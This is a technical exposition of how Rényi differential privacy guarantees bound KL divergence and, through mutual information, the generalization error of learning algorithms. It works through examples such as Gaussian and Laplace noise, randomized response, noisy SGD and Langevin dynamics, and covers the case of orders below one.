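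For Gaussian noise, the bound overstates the KL divergence by a factor of exactly α, because the Rényi divergence of order α is α times the KL divergence. If the data holder reports only that the noisy average is (16, 0.08)-RDP, the bound on the KL divergence is 0.08, while the true value is 0.005, one sixteenth of the bound.

The shape of F explains the factor. The second derivative of F at 1 is the variance of the privacy loss under P, so for α close to 1

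D_α ≈ KL + ((α−1)/2) · Var_P(L).

The overstatement therefore grows with the order and with the variance of L. The formula is exact for Gaussian noise. Here the variance of L is 0.01, twice the KL divergence, so at order 16 the formula gives 0.005 + 7.5 · 0.01 = 0.08.

Other kinds of noise behave similarly when neighbouring datasets are hard to tell apart. van Erven and Harremoës note that, for a smooth family of distributions with parameter θ, the divergence of order α between the distributions at two nearby values θ and θ′ is close to (α/2) · J · (θ−θ′)². Here J is the Fisher information, which measures how fast the distribution changes with θ. The ratio of D_α to the KL divergence is therefore again close to α. They know of no reference that gives the exact conditions for this approximation.

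The approximation gets worse at high orders. With Laplace noise of the same standard deviation as in the running example, the divergence at order 2 is twice the KL divergence, but at order 16 it is only about ten times as large (0.098 against 0.0095).

If the whole RDP curve is available, an analyst should use the order nearest 1, because D_α tends to the KL divergence as α falls towards 1 for any pair of distributions with a finite divergence at some order above 1. The lowest order on the short list that Mironov tested is 1.5, which gives 0.0075 for the noisy average, 50% above the true KL divergence.

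If only one high order is available, the analyst can still recover much of the loss, because RDP bounds the divergence in both directions. Write r for the ratio P/Q and let w = α/(2α−1). For every r > 0 and α > 1,

α(α−1) · (r log r − r + 1) ≤ w · [r^α − 1 − α(r−1)] + (1−w) · [r^(1−α) − 1 + (α−1)(r−1)].

Both sides and their first derivatives are zero at r = 1. The second derivative is α(α−1)/r on the left and α(α−1) · [w·r^(α−2) + (1−w)·r^(−α−1)] on the right. The bracket is a weighted arithmetic mean, so it is at least as large as the corresponding weighted geometric mean, which is 1/r. The second derivative on the right is therefore at least as large as the one on the left everywhere, and the inequality follows.

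Now average both sides under Q, where r has mean 1. The left-hand side becomes α(α−1) · KL(P‖Q). The two brackets become e^((α−1)D_α(P‖Q)) − 1 and e^((α−1)D_α(Q‖P)) − 1, and RDP bounds both by e^((α−1)ε) − 1. This gives

KL(P‖Q) ≤ (e^((α−1)ε) − 1) / (α(α−1)).

For small ε, the right-hand side is close to ε/α. For (16, 0.08)-RDP, the bound is 0.0097, less than twice the true KL divergence for the noisy average, without assuming any particular type of noise. The exponential makes the bound useless for weak guarantees, where ε is large. At order 16, the plain bound KL ≤ ε is better once ε exceeds about 0.28.

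### A sharper bound under pure differential privacy

Pure ε-DP bounds the divergence of order ∞ by ε, so monotonicity alone gives KL ≤ ε. The guarantee also limits how small P/Q can be, and using both limits gives

KL(P‖Q) ≤ ε · tanh(ε/2) ≤ ε²/2,

where tanh(ε/2) = (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

The proof replaces P/Q by the most extreme ratio possible. Under ε-DP, the ratio r = P/Q always lies between e^(−ε) and e^ε, and its mean under Q is 1. The KL divergence is the mean of r log r under Q. Since r log r is a convex function of r, its mean is largest when r takes only the two extreme values. For the mean of r to be 1, the value e^ε must have probability 1/(e^ε+1) under Q, and e^(−ε) must have probability e^ε/(e^ε+1). The mean of r log r is then

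ε · e^ε/(e^ε+1) − ε · 1/(e^ε+1) = ε · tanh(ε/2).

Bun and Steinke use the same two-valued ratio to prove that ε-DP implies (ε²/2)-zCDP. At order 1 this gives ε²/2, which improves on Dwork and Rothblum's bound of ε(e^ε − 1)/2. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues use the tanh form in their generalization bounds and credit it to the paper that introduced Gaussian differential privacy.

No better bound in terms of ε alone is possible, because randomized response attains this one. With p = 0.75 and two datasets whose true answers differ, the ratio P/Q is either 3 or 1/3. The mechanism satisfies ε-DP with ε = log 3 = 1.099, and its divergences are the same in both directions:

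| Order | Divergence for p = 0.75 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.549 |
| 2 | 0.847 |
| ∞ | 1.099 |

Here tanh(ε/2) is 1/2, so the tanh bound gives 0.549, which is the true KL divergence. A guarantee at order 2 would overstate the divergence by 54%, and the plain bound from order ∞ would overstate it by a factor of two.

The benefit of the sharper bound depends strongly on ε:

| ε | Plain bound ε | ε²/2 | ε · tanh(ε/2) |
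|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 1.099 | 1.099 | 0.603 | 0.549 |
| 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 4.93 |

For a strong guarantee such as ε = 0.1, the plain bound of ε is twenty times too large, while ε²/2 is nearly exact. For ε above 2, the quadratic bound is worse than the plain one. At ε = 5, the KL divergence of randomized response is within 2% of ε, so the divergence at order 1 can be only slightly smaller, in relative terms, than at higher orders.

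A 0.1-DP mechanism thus has almost the same KL bound as the noisy average, which is 0.1-GDP but not ε-DP for any ε. The two guarantees are therefore practically equivalent for bounding generalization error through the KL divergence.

Nuradha, George and Hirche (2026), in *Information Contraction under (ε,δ)-Differentially Private Mechanisms*, study random inputs under local differential privacy, where each person randomizes her own record before handing it over, so any two possible records count as neighbours. They bound the KL divergence between the output distributions by a multiple of the total variation distance between the input distributions. When δ = 0, the multiple is ε · tanh(ε/2).

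Suppose two towns answer a survey by randomized response with p = 0.75, and the true share of yes answers is 30% in one and 40% in the other. The total variation distance between the inputs is 0.1, so the bound on the KL divergence between the reported answers is 0.055. The actual divergence is 0.005, so the bound is loose when the two input distributions are similar. It is exact when everyone's true answer is yes in one town and no in the other.

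When δ is positive, an (ε, δ)-DP guarantee alone does not keep the KL divergence finite, but adding a lower limit on the output probabilities does. If there are finitely many outputs and each has probability at least q under Q, a corollary by Nuradha and colleagues gives

D_∞(P‖Q) ≤ log(e^ε + δ/q).

By monotonicity, the same number bounds the KL divergence and the Rényi divergence of every order in between. For example, if a (0.1, 0.001)-DP mechanism gives each of its possible answers with probability at least 0.01 on every dataset, the KL divergence is at most 0.187. The bound becomes infinite as the minimum probability q approaches zero, so it does not help when outputs are continuous, as with Gaussian noise.

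### A small KL divergence does not imply RDP

In an example by van Erven and Harremoës, the KL divergence is finite but the Rényi divergence is infinite at every order above 1. P has the density e^(−2|x|) and Q is the standard Gaussian. The tails of P are much heavier than those of Q, and the expectation in the Rényi divergence is an integral over a function proportional to

exp((α−1)x²/2 − 2α|x|).

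For any α above 1, the quadratic term eventually dominates and the integral diverges. The KL divergence averages only the logarithm of the ratio. This logarithm grows like x²/2 and has a finite average under P, 0.169.

The graph of F jumps to infinity immediately to the right of 1. The tangent from the left still has a finite slope, equal to the KL divergence, but every secant to the right has infinite slope. This is why van Erven and Harremoës define the divergence of order 1 as the limit from below.

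The divergence can also jump to infinity at a higher order. Androulakis and John give an example in which P assigns probability 2^(−i) to each positive integer i and Q assigns probabilities proportional to 4^(−i). The divergence is finite at every order below 2 and infinite from order 2 on. The KL divergence is 0.288, and the divergence at order 1.5 is 0.664. A mechanism with these two output distributions on its only two possible datasets would satisfy RDP at order 1.5, but an analyst who checked only orders from 2 upwards would find no guarantee.

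Such a cutoff can occur with ordinary Gaussian noise if the noise level depends on the data. Suppose P and Q are Gaussians with the same mean, but the variance of P is 10% larger. By the general Gaussian formula in van Erven and Harremoës, the divergence of P from Q is infinite at every order of 11 or more, because P is vastly more likely than Q far out in the tails. The KL divergence is only 0.0023, less than half that of the noisy average. If no other pair of neighbours had a larger KL divergence, the algorithm would have a better KL bound than the noisy average, even though it does not satisfy RDP at order 16 for any finite ε.

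## From one changed record to a bound on generalization error

The proof first turns the KL bound between neighbours into a bound on the mutual information I(S;W), then uses that to bound the generalization error. It is easier to follow in reverse, starting with why low mutual information implies low generalization error.

### Information and bias

The link between information and error comes from work on selective reporting. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, describe an analyst with blood samples from 1,000 people on a diet. She computes how strongly each of 2,000 genes correlates with weight loss and reports the strongest correlation. Even if no gene has any effect, the largest of the 2,000 noisy estimates will look like a real effect.

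In general, the analyst has estimates φ_1, …, φ_m with true values μ_1, …, μ_m, and she reports the one with index T, which may depend on the data. If each φ_i − μ_i is σ-sub-Gaussian, the average error of the reported value satisfies

|E[φ_T − μ_T]| ≤ σ · √(2 · I(T; φ)),

where φ stands for the whole list of estimates. If she picks T before seeing the data, the mutual information is zero and so is the bias. If the 2,000 estimates are independent Gaussian noise and she reports the largest, the mutual information is log 2,000 = 7.6 and the bound is 3.9σ. The true average of the largest estimate is about 3.4σ. If she reports a random one of the 100 largest instead, the mutual information falls to log 20 = 3.0 and the bound to 2.4σ. Randomness in the choice therefore reduces the bias, and private algorithms rely on the same effect.

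Xu and Raginsky extended the result to learning algorithms with infinitely many possible outputs. For N independent records and a σ-sub-Gaussian loss,

|E[gen(W, S)]| ≤ √(2σ² · I(S;W) / N).

The proof compares the real situation with one in which the model comes from a different dataset. Let P be the joint distribution of S and W, and let Q be the product of their marginals, under which S and W are independent. For any function g of the pair, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives

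KL(P‖Q) ≥ E_P[g] − log E_Q[e^g].

It holds because the left-hand side minus the right-hand side equals the KL divergence of P from the distribution whose density with respect to Q is proportional to e^g.

Now let g = λ · gen(W, S) for some number λ. Under Q the model does not depend on the dataset, so for each fixed w the gap gen(w, S) has mean zero. As an average over N independent records, it is also (σ/√N)-sub-Gaussian, so log E_Q[e^g] is at most λ²σ²/(2N). KL(P‖Q) is the mutual information by definition, which leaves

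I(S;W) ≥ λ · E[gen(W, S)] − λ²σ²/(2N).

The right-hand side is largest at λ = N · E[gen(W, S)]/σ², where it equals N · E[gen(W, S)]²/(2σ²). Solving for the expected error gives the theorem. (Xu and Raginsky use the empirical loss where this proof uses the gap. The gap is the safer choice, because the empirical loss of an independent pair also varies with the population loss of the model.)

### Adding up the records

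To bound I(S;W), start from the chain rule for mutual information:

I(S;W) = I(Z_1; W) + I(Z_2; W | Z_1) + … + I(Z_N; W | Z_1, …, Z_(N−1)).

Each term measures what the output reveals about one record to someone who already knows the earlier ones. Because the records are independent, the term cannot fall if that person also knows the later ones:

I(Z_i; W | Z_1, …, Z_(i−1)) ≤ I(Z_i; W | all other records).

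When the records are independent, the left-hand side equals the information that Z_i shares with W and the earlier records together, and the right-hand side equals the information that Z_i shares with W and all the other records together. The left-hand side is therefore no larger, because adding variables never lowers mutual information. The inequality can fail for dependent records. If every record were a copy of the same coin flip, the other records would determine Z_i and the right-hand side would be zero, even for an algorithm that published the flip.

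For one of these terms, fix all records except Z_i and write P_z for the output distribution when Z_i = z. The term is then the average KL divergence of P_z from the mixture of all the P_z′, weighted by how likely each value z′ is. KL divergence is convex in its second argument, so this is at most the average of KL(P_z‖P_z′) over two independent draws z and z′. The two datasets behind P_z and P_z′ differ only in record i, so RDP bounds each of these divergences by ε. Hence

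I(S;W) ≤ Nε and |E[gen(W, S)]| ≤ √(2σ²ε).

For a loss in [0,1], the bound is √(ε/2), the same number that Pinsker's inequality gives by way of total variation.

The noisy average of 1,000 records has a KL divergence of at most 0.005 between its output distributions on neighbouring datasets, so its expected generalization error is at most 0.05. An analyst who knows only that it is (16, 0.08)-RDP and uses KL ≤ 0.08 gets an error bound of 0.20. Using both directions of the same guarantee tightens the KL bound to 0.0097 and the error bound to 0.07.

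For fair coin flips the true value is 0.0005, a hundredth of the best of these bounds. Part of the gap comes from adding up worst cases. The chain-rule argument gives I(S;W) ≤ 5, while the actual mutual information is about 0.63. (The average of the flips has variance 0.00025 and the noise has variance 0.0001, and ½ · log(1 + 2.5) = 0.63.) With this value, Xu and Raginsky's theorem gives a bound of 0.018. The rest of the gap comes from the theorem, which must hold for any loss function with the same σ.

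### Why the bound does not shrink with N

The number of records cancels in √(2σ²ε), so more data tightens the bound only if it also lowers ε. The earlier version of the noisy average, with 100 records and ten times the noise, has the same ε of 0.005 and therefore the same bound of 0.05, although its true generalization error is ten times larger. If the data holder keeps the noise at 0.01 and collects 10,000 records, the sensitivity falls to 0.0001, the KL divergence to 0.00005 and the bound to 0.005.

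A randomized version of the lookup table shows why no proof that uses only the KL bound between neighbours can avoid this. The algorithm takes a list of all possible patients, far more than N of them, and publishes a diagnosis for each. If a patient has no record, a fair coin flip decides the diagnosis. Each record shifts the log-odds of its patient's published diagnosis by 0.1 towards the recorded one, so a patient with one record gets the recorded diagnosis with probability 0.525.

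Replacing a record removes one shift and adds another, so the log-odds move by at most 0.2 in total. This keeps the KL divergence between neighbours at or below 0.2²/8 = 0.005, the same as for the noisy average. The table is wrong for 47.5% of the patients in the dataset and for 50% of new ones. Its generalization error is therefore 0.025, half the bound, and stays there as N grows, provided the list of possible patients remains much longer than N. Bounds that shrink with N at a fixed ε require a further assumption, such as a limited number of possible records.

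### Other bounds based on one record

For ε-DP algorithms, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues collected three earlier bounds that also depend only on ε, and derived one of their own. The table below lists all four for a loss in [0,1], along with the chain-rule bound that uses the sharp KL bound ε · tanh(ε/2).

| Basis of the bound | Formula | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform stability | e^ε − 1 | 0.105 | 1.72 | 6.39 |
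| Max-information | √(ε/2) | 0.224 | 0.707 | 1.00 |
| Mutual information | ε/2 | 0.050 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| Randomized subsample | √(−2 · log(½ + ½e^(−ε²/2))) | 0.071 | 0.662 | 1.06 |
| Chain rule with ε · tanh(ε/2) | √(ε · tanh(ε/2)/2) | 0.050 | 0.481 | 0.873 |

The generalization error of such a loss never exceeds 1, so only the last bound still has any content at ε = 2.

The uniform-stability bound is the folklore bound with δ = 0. Max-information is the logarithm of the largest value of the joint probability of a dataset and an output divided by the product of their separate probabilities. It is never smaller than the mutual information, and for an ε-DP algorithm it is at most Nε. This gives a bound of √(ε/2), the same as the chain-rule argument gives with KL ≤ ε. The mutual-information row uses I(S;W) ≤ Nε²/2, which follows from the same argument with KL ≤ ε²/2. For strong privacy, most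 of the difference between these rows therefore comes from the choice of KL bound.

The randomized-subsample bound starts from 2N records in N pairs. A fair coin decides which record of each pair enters the training set, and the bound depends on how much the output reveals about the coins. That information is at most N · log 2, whereas I(S;W) can be infinite, for instance when a deterministic algorithm processes continuous data. For one pair, the proof compares the actual output distribution P with an even mixture of P and the distribution Q that the other record would have produced:

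KL(P‖½P + ½Q) ≤ −log(½ + ½e^(−KL(P‖Q))).

The right-hand side is at most log 2, so the resulting bound levels off at 1.18 as privacy weakens, just above the trivial bound of 1. For strong privacy, the bound is about 0.71ε, which is worse than ε/2. The bound also applies to Gaussian differential privacy (GDP), with μ in place of ε. The noisy average is 0.1-GDP, so its bound is 0.071, compared with 0.05 from the chain rule.

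### Bounds that hold with high probability

All these results concern an average, which can hide rare failures. Suppose an algorithm publishes the original lookup table with probability 1% and otherwise publishes a model that answers "healthy" for everyone. Its expected generalization error is 0.005, but one run in a hundred has a gap of about 0.5. Positive and negative gaps can also cancel in the average. A user who trains one model on one dataset would rather know the probability of a large gap.

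Mutual information gives some control over this probability. Xu and Raginsky show that

E|gen(W, S)| ≤ √(2σ² · (I(S;W) + log 2) / N),

where the absolute value rules out cancellation. For a loss in [0,1], Esposito, Gastpar and Issa (2019), in *Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage*, quote a direct bound on the probability that the gap exceeds η in either direction:

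Pr[|gen(W, S)| > η] ≤ (I(S;W) + log 2) / (2Nη² − log 2).

At a fixed level of information, this bound falls only in proportion to 1/N. For a model chosen before anyone saw the data, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 2 · exp(−2Nη²), which falls exponentially with N.

Rényi divergences of order above 1 restore the exponential decay. As before, let P be the joint distribution of S and W and Q the product of their marginals, and let A be the event that the gap exceeds η. For every α > 1, Esposito and colleagues prove

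P(A) ≤ [Q(A) · e^(D_α(P‖Q))]^((α−1)/α).

The short proof in Esposito, Gastpar and Issa (2020), in *Robust Generalization via α-Mutual Information*, uses Hölder's inequality. P(A) is the expectation under Q of the indicator of A times the ratio P/Q, so

P(A) ≤ Q(A)^((α−1)/α) · (E_Q[(P/Q)^α])^(1/α),

and the last factor equals e^(((α−1)/α) · D_α(P‖Q)). Under Q the model is independent of the data, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to Q(A).

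This bound uses the divergence of the joint distribution from the product of the marginals, whereas an RDP guarantee bounds the divergence between output distributions on neighbouring datasets. The chain rule connects the two at order 1, but Rényi divergences of other orders have no such chain rule, so substituting the ε of an RDP guarantee for D_α(P‖Q) would be a mistake.

The noisy average is simple enough that we can compute the right quantity, D_2(P‖Q). With 1,000 fair coin flips, it is about log 3.5 = 1.25. The table compares the resulting bounds on the probability of a gap above 0.1.

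| Basis of the bound | Value | Bound on the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, from the chain rule | 5 | 0.29 |
| Mutual information, computed directly | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 1.25 | 0.00012 |
| Maximal leakage | 3.7 | 0.0000002 |
| Model fixed in advance | – | 0.000000004 |

The choice of order involves a trade-off. To keep the probability below β, it is enough to have

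N ≥ [D_α(P‖Q) + log 2 + (α/(α−1)) · log(1/β)] / (2η²).

Lowering the order α reduces the divergence but raises the factor in front of log(1/β), which is 2 at order 2 and 11 at order 1.1. As α approaches 1, the bound on the probability tends to 1, so this method gives no useful bound when the divergence is the KL divergence.

Maximal leakage, written 𝓛, belongs to the other end of the scale, α = ∞. It is the logarithm of the integral, over all outputs w, of the largest density that any possible dataset gives to w. The bound is 2 · exp(𝓛 − 2Nη²). Esposito and colleagues find that 𝓛 = log(1 + 1/(s√(2π))) when Gaussian noise with standard deviation s protects a statistic between 0 and 1, which gives 3.7 for s = 0.01. Liu and colleagues point out that an analyst can compute maximal leakage without knowing how likely each record is, because it depends on the data distribution only through which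 records are possible.

Maximal leakage is below Nε for any ε-DP algorithm, but this bound is often far too weak. The Laplace version of the running example has ε = 0.141 and N = 1,000, so Nε is 141. The exponent is then 141 − 20 = 121, so the bound on the probability exceeds 1 and is useless. Calculating the leakage directly gives 𝓛 = log(1 + 141) = 5.0 and a probability of at most 0.0000006. The Nε bound gives exponential decay only if ε is below 2η², which is 0.02 here.

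### Noisy stochastic gradient descent

The noisy average publishes a single number, whereas training a neural network takes thousands of steps. In noisy stochastic gradient descent, each step computes the gradient of the loss on a random batch of B records, limits the length of each record's gradient, and adds Gaussian noise. The noise scale ν is the standard deviation of the noise relative to that limit. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues cite an approximation for T such steps, according to which the algorithm is roughly μ-GDP with

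μ ≈ (B/N) · √(T · (e^(1/ν²) − 1)).

The paper gives the same formula for a private version of Adam. Since μ-GDP bounds the KL divergence between neighbours by μ²/2, the expected generalization error is at most σμ, or μ/2 for a loss in [0,1].

For example, take N = 60,000 records, batches of 600 and T = 1,500 steps, or 15 passes through the data. With ν = 2, μ is about 0.21 and the bound is 0.10. If the loss counts wrong answers and the model gets 5% of its training records wrong on average, its expected error rate on new records is at most about 15%. With half the noise, ν = 1, the bound rises to 0.25. These figures are estimates rather than strict guarantees because they rely on the approximation, which is accurate for many steps with small batches.

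More data does lower the bound here. With ten times as many records, the same batch size and again 15 passes, μ falls by a factor of √10 and the bound drops from 0.10 to 0.033. Each record is less likely to be in any given batch, which lowers ε even though the noise scale stays the same.

### Langevin dynamics

Langevin dynamics is the continuous-time counterpart of noisy gradient descent. The parameters W_t of the model follow

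dW_t = −∇L_S(W_t) dt + v√2 dB_t,

where L_S is the empirical loss, B_t is Brownian motion and v sets the strength of the noise. Replacing one record changes the gradient of L_S by at most G/N, where G is the largest difference between the loss gradients of two records at the same parameters. Dupuis, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues (2025), in *Rényi Differential Privacy for Heavy-Tailed SDEs via Fractional Poincaré Inequalities*, prove, under regularity conditions on the densities, that at time t and every order α ≥ 2,

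D_α ≤ αG²t / (2v²N²).

Their result allows the noise to include heavy-tailed jumps (occasional very large steps) on top of the Brownian motion. Such noise is relevant because gradient descent on neural networks can itself produce heavy-tailed distributions.

Rényi divergence never decreases as its order increases, so the bound at order 2 also limits the KL divergence, and the expected generalization error is at most (σG/(vN)) · √(2t). Suppose N = 10,000, v = 0.01 and t = 10, and the algorithm limits each gradient to length 1, so that G is at most 2. Then ε at order 2 is 0.004, and the generalization bound for a loss in [0,1] is 0.045. Girsanov's theorem, which compares two diffusions with the same noise and different drifts, bounds the KL divergence by a quarter of this ε, which halves the generalization bound to 0.022.

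These bounds grow with the running time t. Dupuis and colleagues remove the growth if the distribution of W_t satisfies a Poincaré inequality, which limits the variance of any smooth function by how much the function changes locally and over jumps. Let γ be the constant in this inequality. If γα²G²/(2v²N²) is below 1, then at every time

D_α ≤ −log(1 − γα²G²/(2v²N²)).

With γ = 5 in the example, ε at order 2 is about 0.004 however long the algorithm runs. Chourasia and colleagues had obtained this kind of guarantee in 2021, but only for Gaussian noise. They used a stronger condition, the logarithmic Sobolev inequality, which may fail when the noise has heavy tails.

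Without Brownian motion, the guarantee weakens as the number of parameters d grows. Let a be the tail index of the jumps, which lies between 1 and 2 and is smaller for heavier tails. An earlier analysis gave (0, δ)-DP with δ proportional to d^((1+a)/2)/N, while Dupuis and colleagues obtain d^((2−a)/4)/N. For a million parameters and a = 1.5, the factor in front of 1/N falls from about 30 million to about 6. This comparison omits constants, one of which may depend on d, but the earlier bound was still too weak to be useful for large models.

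### Does generalization require worst-case privacy?

An RDP guarantee must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including pairs that almost never occur. Generalization concerns data from one distribution, so this requirement may be stronger than necessary for generalization.

The chain-rule proof supports the objection. It uses only the average KL divergence between neighbours, taken over the random dataset and a fresh replacement for one record. If only 1% of the records in the running example are ones and the rest are zeros, a fresh replacement differs from the old record with probability about 2%. The average KL divergence is then 0.0001 instead of 0.005, and the bound on the expected error falls from 0.05 to 0.007.

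Wang, Lei and Fienberg (2016), in *On-Average KL-Privacy and its equivalence to Generalization for Max-Entropy Mechanisms*, turn such an average into a privacy definition. It is much weaker than differential privacy, and for algorithms that sample from a Gibbs distribution it is equivalent to generalization. Such an algorithm chooses the model w with probability proportional to

π(w) · exp(−b · [ℓ(w, Z_1) + … + ℓ(w, Z_N)]),

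where π is a fixed starting distribution and b controls how strongly the algorithm favours models that fit the data. (Xu and Raginsky arrive at the same family by minimizing the empirical loss plus a penalty on an upper bound for the mutual information.)

The equivalence takes only a few lines. If a fresh record Z′ replaces Z_i, the privacy loss is b · [ℓ(W, Z′) − ℓ(W, Z_i)] plus the logarithm of the ratio of the two normalizing constants. The last term averages to zero, because the old and new datasets have the same distribution. Since W has never seen Z′, the average of ℓ(W, Z′) is the expected population loss, while ℓ(W, Z_i), averaged over i as well, gives the expected empirical loss. Therefore

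average KL divergence = b · E[gen(W, S)].

At b = 0.1, an expected generalization error of 0.01 corresponds to an average KL divergence of exactly 0.001. For these algorithms, the expected error is small if and only if the average divergence is small. No such equation holds for the worst-case divergence, which can be much larger.

*Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* relaxes the requirement in another way. It measures stability by the KL divergence between the output distributions on the full dataset and on the dataset with one record removed, averaged over the N records. An algorithm can therefore meet the requirement even if it exposes one person completely. Suppose it publishes the yes-or-no diagnosis of the first of 1,000 patients, or a fair coin flip if that patient's record is missing. The KL divergence is log 2 for the first patient and 0 for everyone else, so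 the average is about 0.0007. The algorithm does not satisfy RDP for any finite ε, but publishing one diagnosis can hardly cause overfitting to 1,000 records. Using KL divergence also ensures that the averaged guarantee still holds when an analyst chooses each query after seeing earlier answers.

Worst-case privacy also doesn't account for how much a query varies. A query for a disease that affects 1% of patients has a standard deviation of about 0.1, while a fair coin flip has one of 0.5, but a range-based bound is the same for both because their values lie between 0 and 1. Shenfeld and Ligett (2021), in *Generalization in the Face of Adaptivity*, trace the harm from repeated queries to a covariance. For a single record, let B(z) be the probability of the published answers if that record equals z, divided by their overall probability. This ratio is a Bayes factor with mean 1. Given the published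 answers, the expected value of a query q on the record differs from its population mean by exactly Cov(q(Z), B(Z)).

The covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations, so the same leak can bias the query about the rare disease only a fifth as much as a query about a fair coin flip. A leak that is uncorrelated with the next query does not bias it. Shenfeld and Ligett use this account to derive guarantees for Laplace and Gaussian noise that scale with the variance of the queries instead of the square of their range.

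These refinements depend on the data distribution, which the analyst usually does not know. If she assumes that 1% of the records are ones but the true share is 50%, her bound of 0.007 is invalid, and the average-case argument gives 0.035 for the true share. The worst-case bound of 0.05 needs no such assumption. It also holds for an adversarial analyst who looks for the query on which the sample is most misleading, as long as she sees the data only through the private output. Russo and Zou treat the two approaches as complementary. Privacy guarantees low bias against any analyst, while their measure of information also applies to selection rules that are not private.

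## Orders below one: why the KL bound fails and what replaces it

An algorithm can depend very little on each record and still violate RDP at every order. Suppose the data holder protects the average of 1,000 records with uniform noise instead of Gaussian noise, again with a standard deviation of 0.01. The noise lies within ±0.0173. Changing one record shifts the range of possible outputs by up to 0.001, so some outputs are possible under one dataset and impossible under the other. These outputs have a total probability of at most 2.9%, but they make the KL divergence and all divergences of higher order infinite.

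The Rényi divergences of order between 0 and 1 stay finite in such cases. They do not bound the KL divergence, so the first step of the previous section's argument fails, but they still bound the expected generalization error.

### The divergence as a measure of overlap

For 0 < α < 1, the formula for the Rényi divergence is the same as before, and a change of sign makes it easier to read:

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(1−α)) · log(1 / ∫ p^α q^(1−α)),

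where p and q are the densities of P and Q. The integral measures how much the two distributions overlap. It equals 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no outputs in common. It never exceeds 1, because p^α q^(1−α) is at most αp + (1−α)q.

An output that is impossible under Q adds nothing to this integral, whereas at orders above 1 it makes the integral infinite. Van Erven and Harremoës show that D_α is infinite at orders below 1 only if P and Q do not overlap. With uniform noise, the integral is at least 0.971 for any two neighbouring datasets, so the divergence of order 1/2 is at most 0.059.

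The divergence still never decreases as the order grows, so for α < 1

D_α(P‖Q) ≤ KL(P‖Q).

For orders α < 1, D_α is at most the KL divergence, so the KL divergence can be arbitrarily large even when D_α is bounded. A bound on D_α is therefore not enough for a generalization bound that relies on limiting the KL divergence.

### A mechanism with a small D_α and an infinite KL divergence

Consider a mechanism that publishes one particular record, say the first, with probability δ and otherwise publishes nothing. If the first record changes from z to z′, the output is z or nothing under P, and z′ or nothing under Q. The only output they share is "nothing", which has probability 1 − δ under both. The overlap is therefore (1−δ)^α · (1−δ)^(1−α) = 1 − δ, and

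D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(1−α)) · log(1/(1−δ)).

For α = 1/2 and δ = 0.01, the Rényi divergence is 0.020, but the KL divergence is infinite because P publishes z with probability 0.01 and Q never does. If any other record changes, the output distribution stays the same.

For any order α below one and any ε > 0, however small, setting δ = 1 − e^(−(1−α)ε) gives a mechanism whose divergence of order α is exactly ε and whose KL divergence is infinite. So no function of α and ε can bound the KL divergence.

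This contradicts a 2021 remark by Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, who derive generalization bounds from the KL divergence between output distributions and note that RDP supplies a KL bound for α ≥ 1. They add, without proof, that the case 0 < α < 1 is "more challenging but still possible to bound". The remark is wrong about the KL divergence between neighbours unless one assumes more about the mechanism.

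The paper deals with discrete data, where the mutual information can stay small even when the KL divergence between neighbours is infinite. If the first record is a fair coin flip and the mechanism reveals it 1% of the time, I(S;W) is 0.01 · log 2 ≈ 0.007. The chain-rule argument cannot give this value because it averages the infinite divergences between neighbours. If the record is instead a continuous measurement, I(S;W) itself is infinite.

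### Comparing orders between 0 and 1

A guarantee at order 1/2 implies guarantees at higher orders below one, such as 0.9 or 0.99. But the bound loosens without limit as the order approaches one, so this method gives no finite bound on the KL divergence.

Swapping P and Q and replacing α by 1 − α leaves the overlap integral unchanged. Only the factor in front of the logarithm differs, which gives the property that van Erven and Harremoës call skew symmetry:

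D_α(P‖Q) = (α/(1−α)) · D_(1−α)(Q‖P).

For 0 < α < 1, the Rényi divergence satisfies D_α(P‖Q) = (α/(1−α)) D_{1−α}(Q‖P), so it is symmetric at α = 1/2. Since a guarantee between neighbours covers both directions, a bound of 0.09 at order 0.9 is equivalent to a bound of 0.01 at order 0.1. Birrell, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Representations and Neural Network Estimation of Rényi Divergences*, divide the divergence by α, which removes the factor α/(1−α) from the identity.

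Now take two orders with 0 < α ≤ β < 1. Skew symmetry turns them into 1 − α and 1 − β, whose order is reversed, and monotonicity then gives a bound in the other direction. Together, the two inequalities are

(α/β) · ((1−β)/(1−α)) · D_β ≤ D_α ≤ D_β.

Solving the left-hand inequality for D_β bounds it by β/(1−β) times the divergence of order 1/2. This factor is 9 at β = 0.9, 99 at β = 0.99 and 999 at β = 0.999, and it tends to infinity as β approaches 1.

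The factor cannot be improved. Let P be the fair die and Q the loaded die that always lands on even numbers. Their overlap is 2^(−α), so D_α(P‖Q) is (α/(1−α)) · log 2. This divergence is about 0.69 at order 1/2 and exactly nine times as large, about 6.2, at order 0.9.

### A KL bound when the density ratio is limited

The counterexample relies on outputs that one dataset makes infinitely more likely than another. Suppose instead that the ratio r = P/Q always lies between e^(−M) and e^M. Then there is a constant c, which depends only on α and M, such that

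KL(P‖Q) ≤ c · D_α(P‖Q).

To find c, compare two functions of the ratio:

a(r) = r log r − r + 1 and b(r) = αr + 1 − α − r^α.

Because the ratio r has mean 1 under Q, the average of a(r) under Q is KL(P‖Q), and the average of b(r) is one minus the overlap integral, which equals 1 − e^(−(1−α)D_α). If a(r) is at most a fixed multiple of b(r) for every possible r, then KL(P‖Q) is at most the same multiple of 1 − e^(−(1−α)D_α).

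Both functions are positive except at r = 1, where they and their first derivatives are zero. Their second derivatives are 1/r and α(1−α)r^(α−2), and the first divided by the second is r^(1−α)/(α(1−α)), which increases with r. By the monotone form of l'Hôpital's rule, a(r)/b(r) then increases with r as well. It is largest at the largest possible ratio, r = e^M. Averaging gives

KL(P‖Q) ≤ (a(e^M)/b(e^M)) · (1 − e^(−(1−α)D_α)).

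Since 1 − e^(−x) is at most x, the constant is

c = (1−α) · (M·e^M − e^M + 1) / (α·e^M + 1 − α − e^(αM)).

The proof uses only the upper limit on P/Q. The lower limit is needed to bound KL(Q‖P) in the same way.

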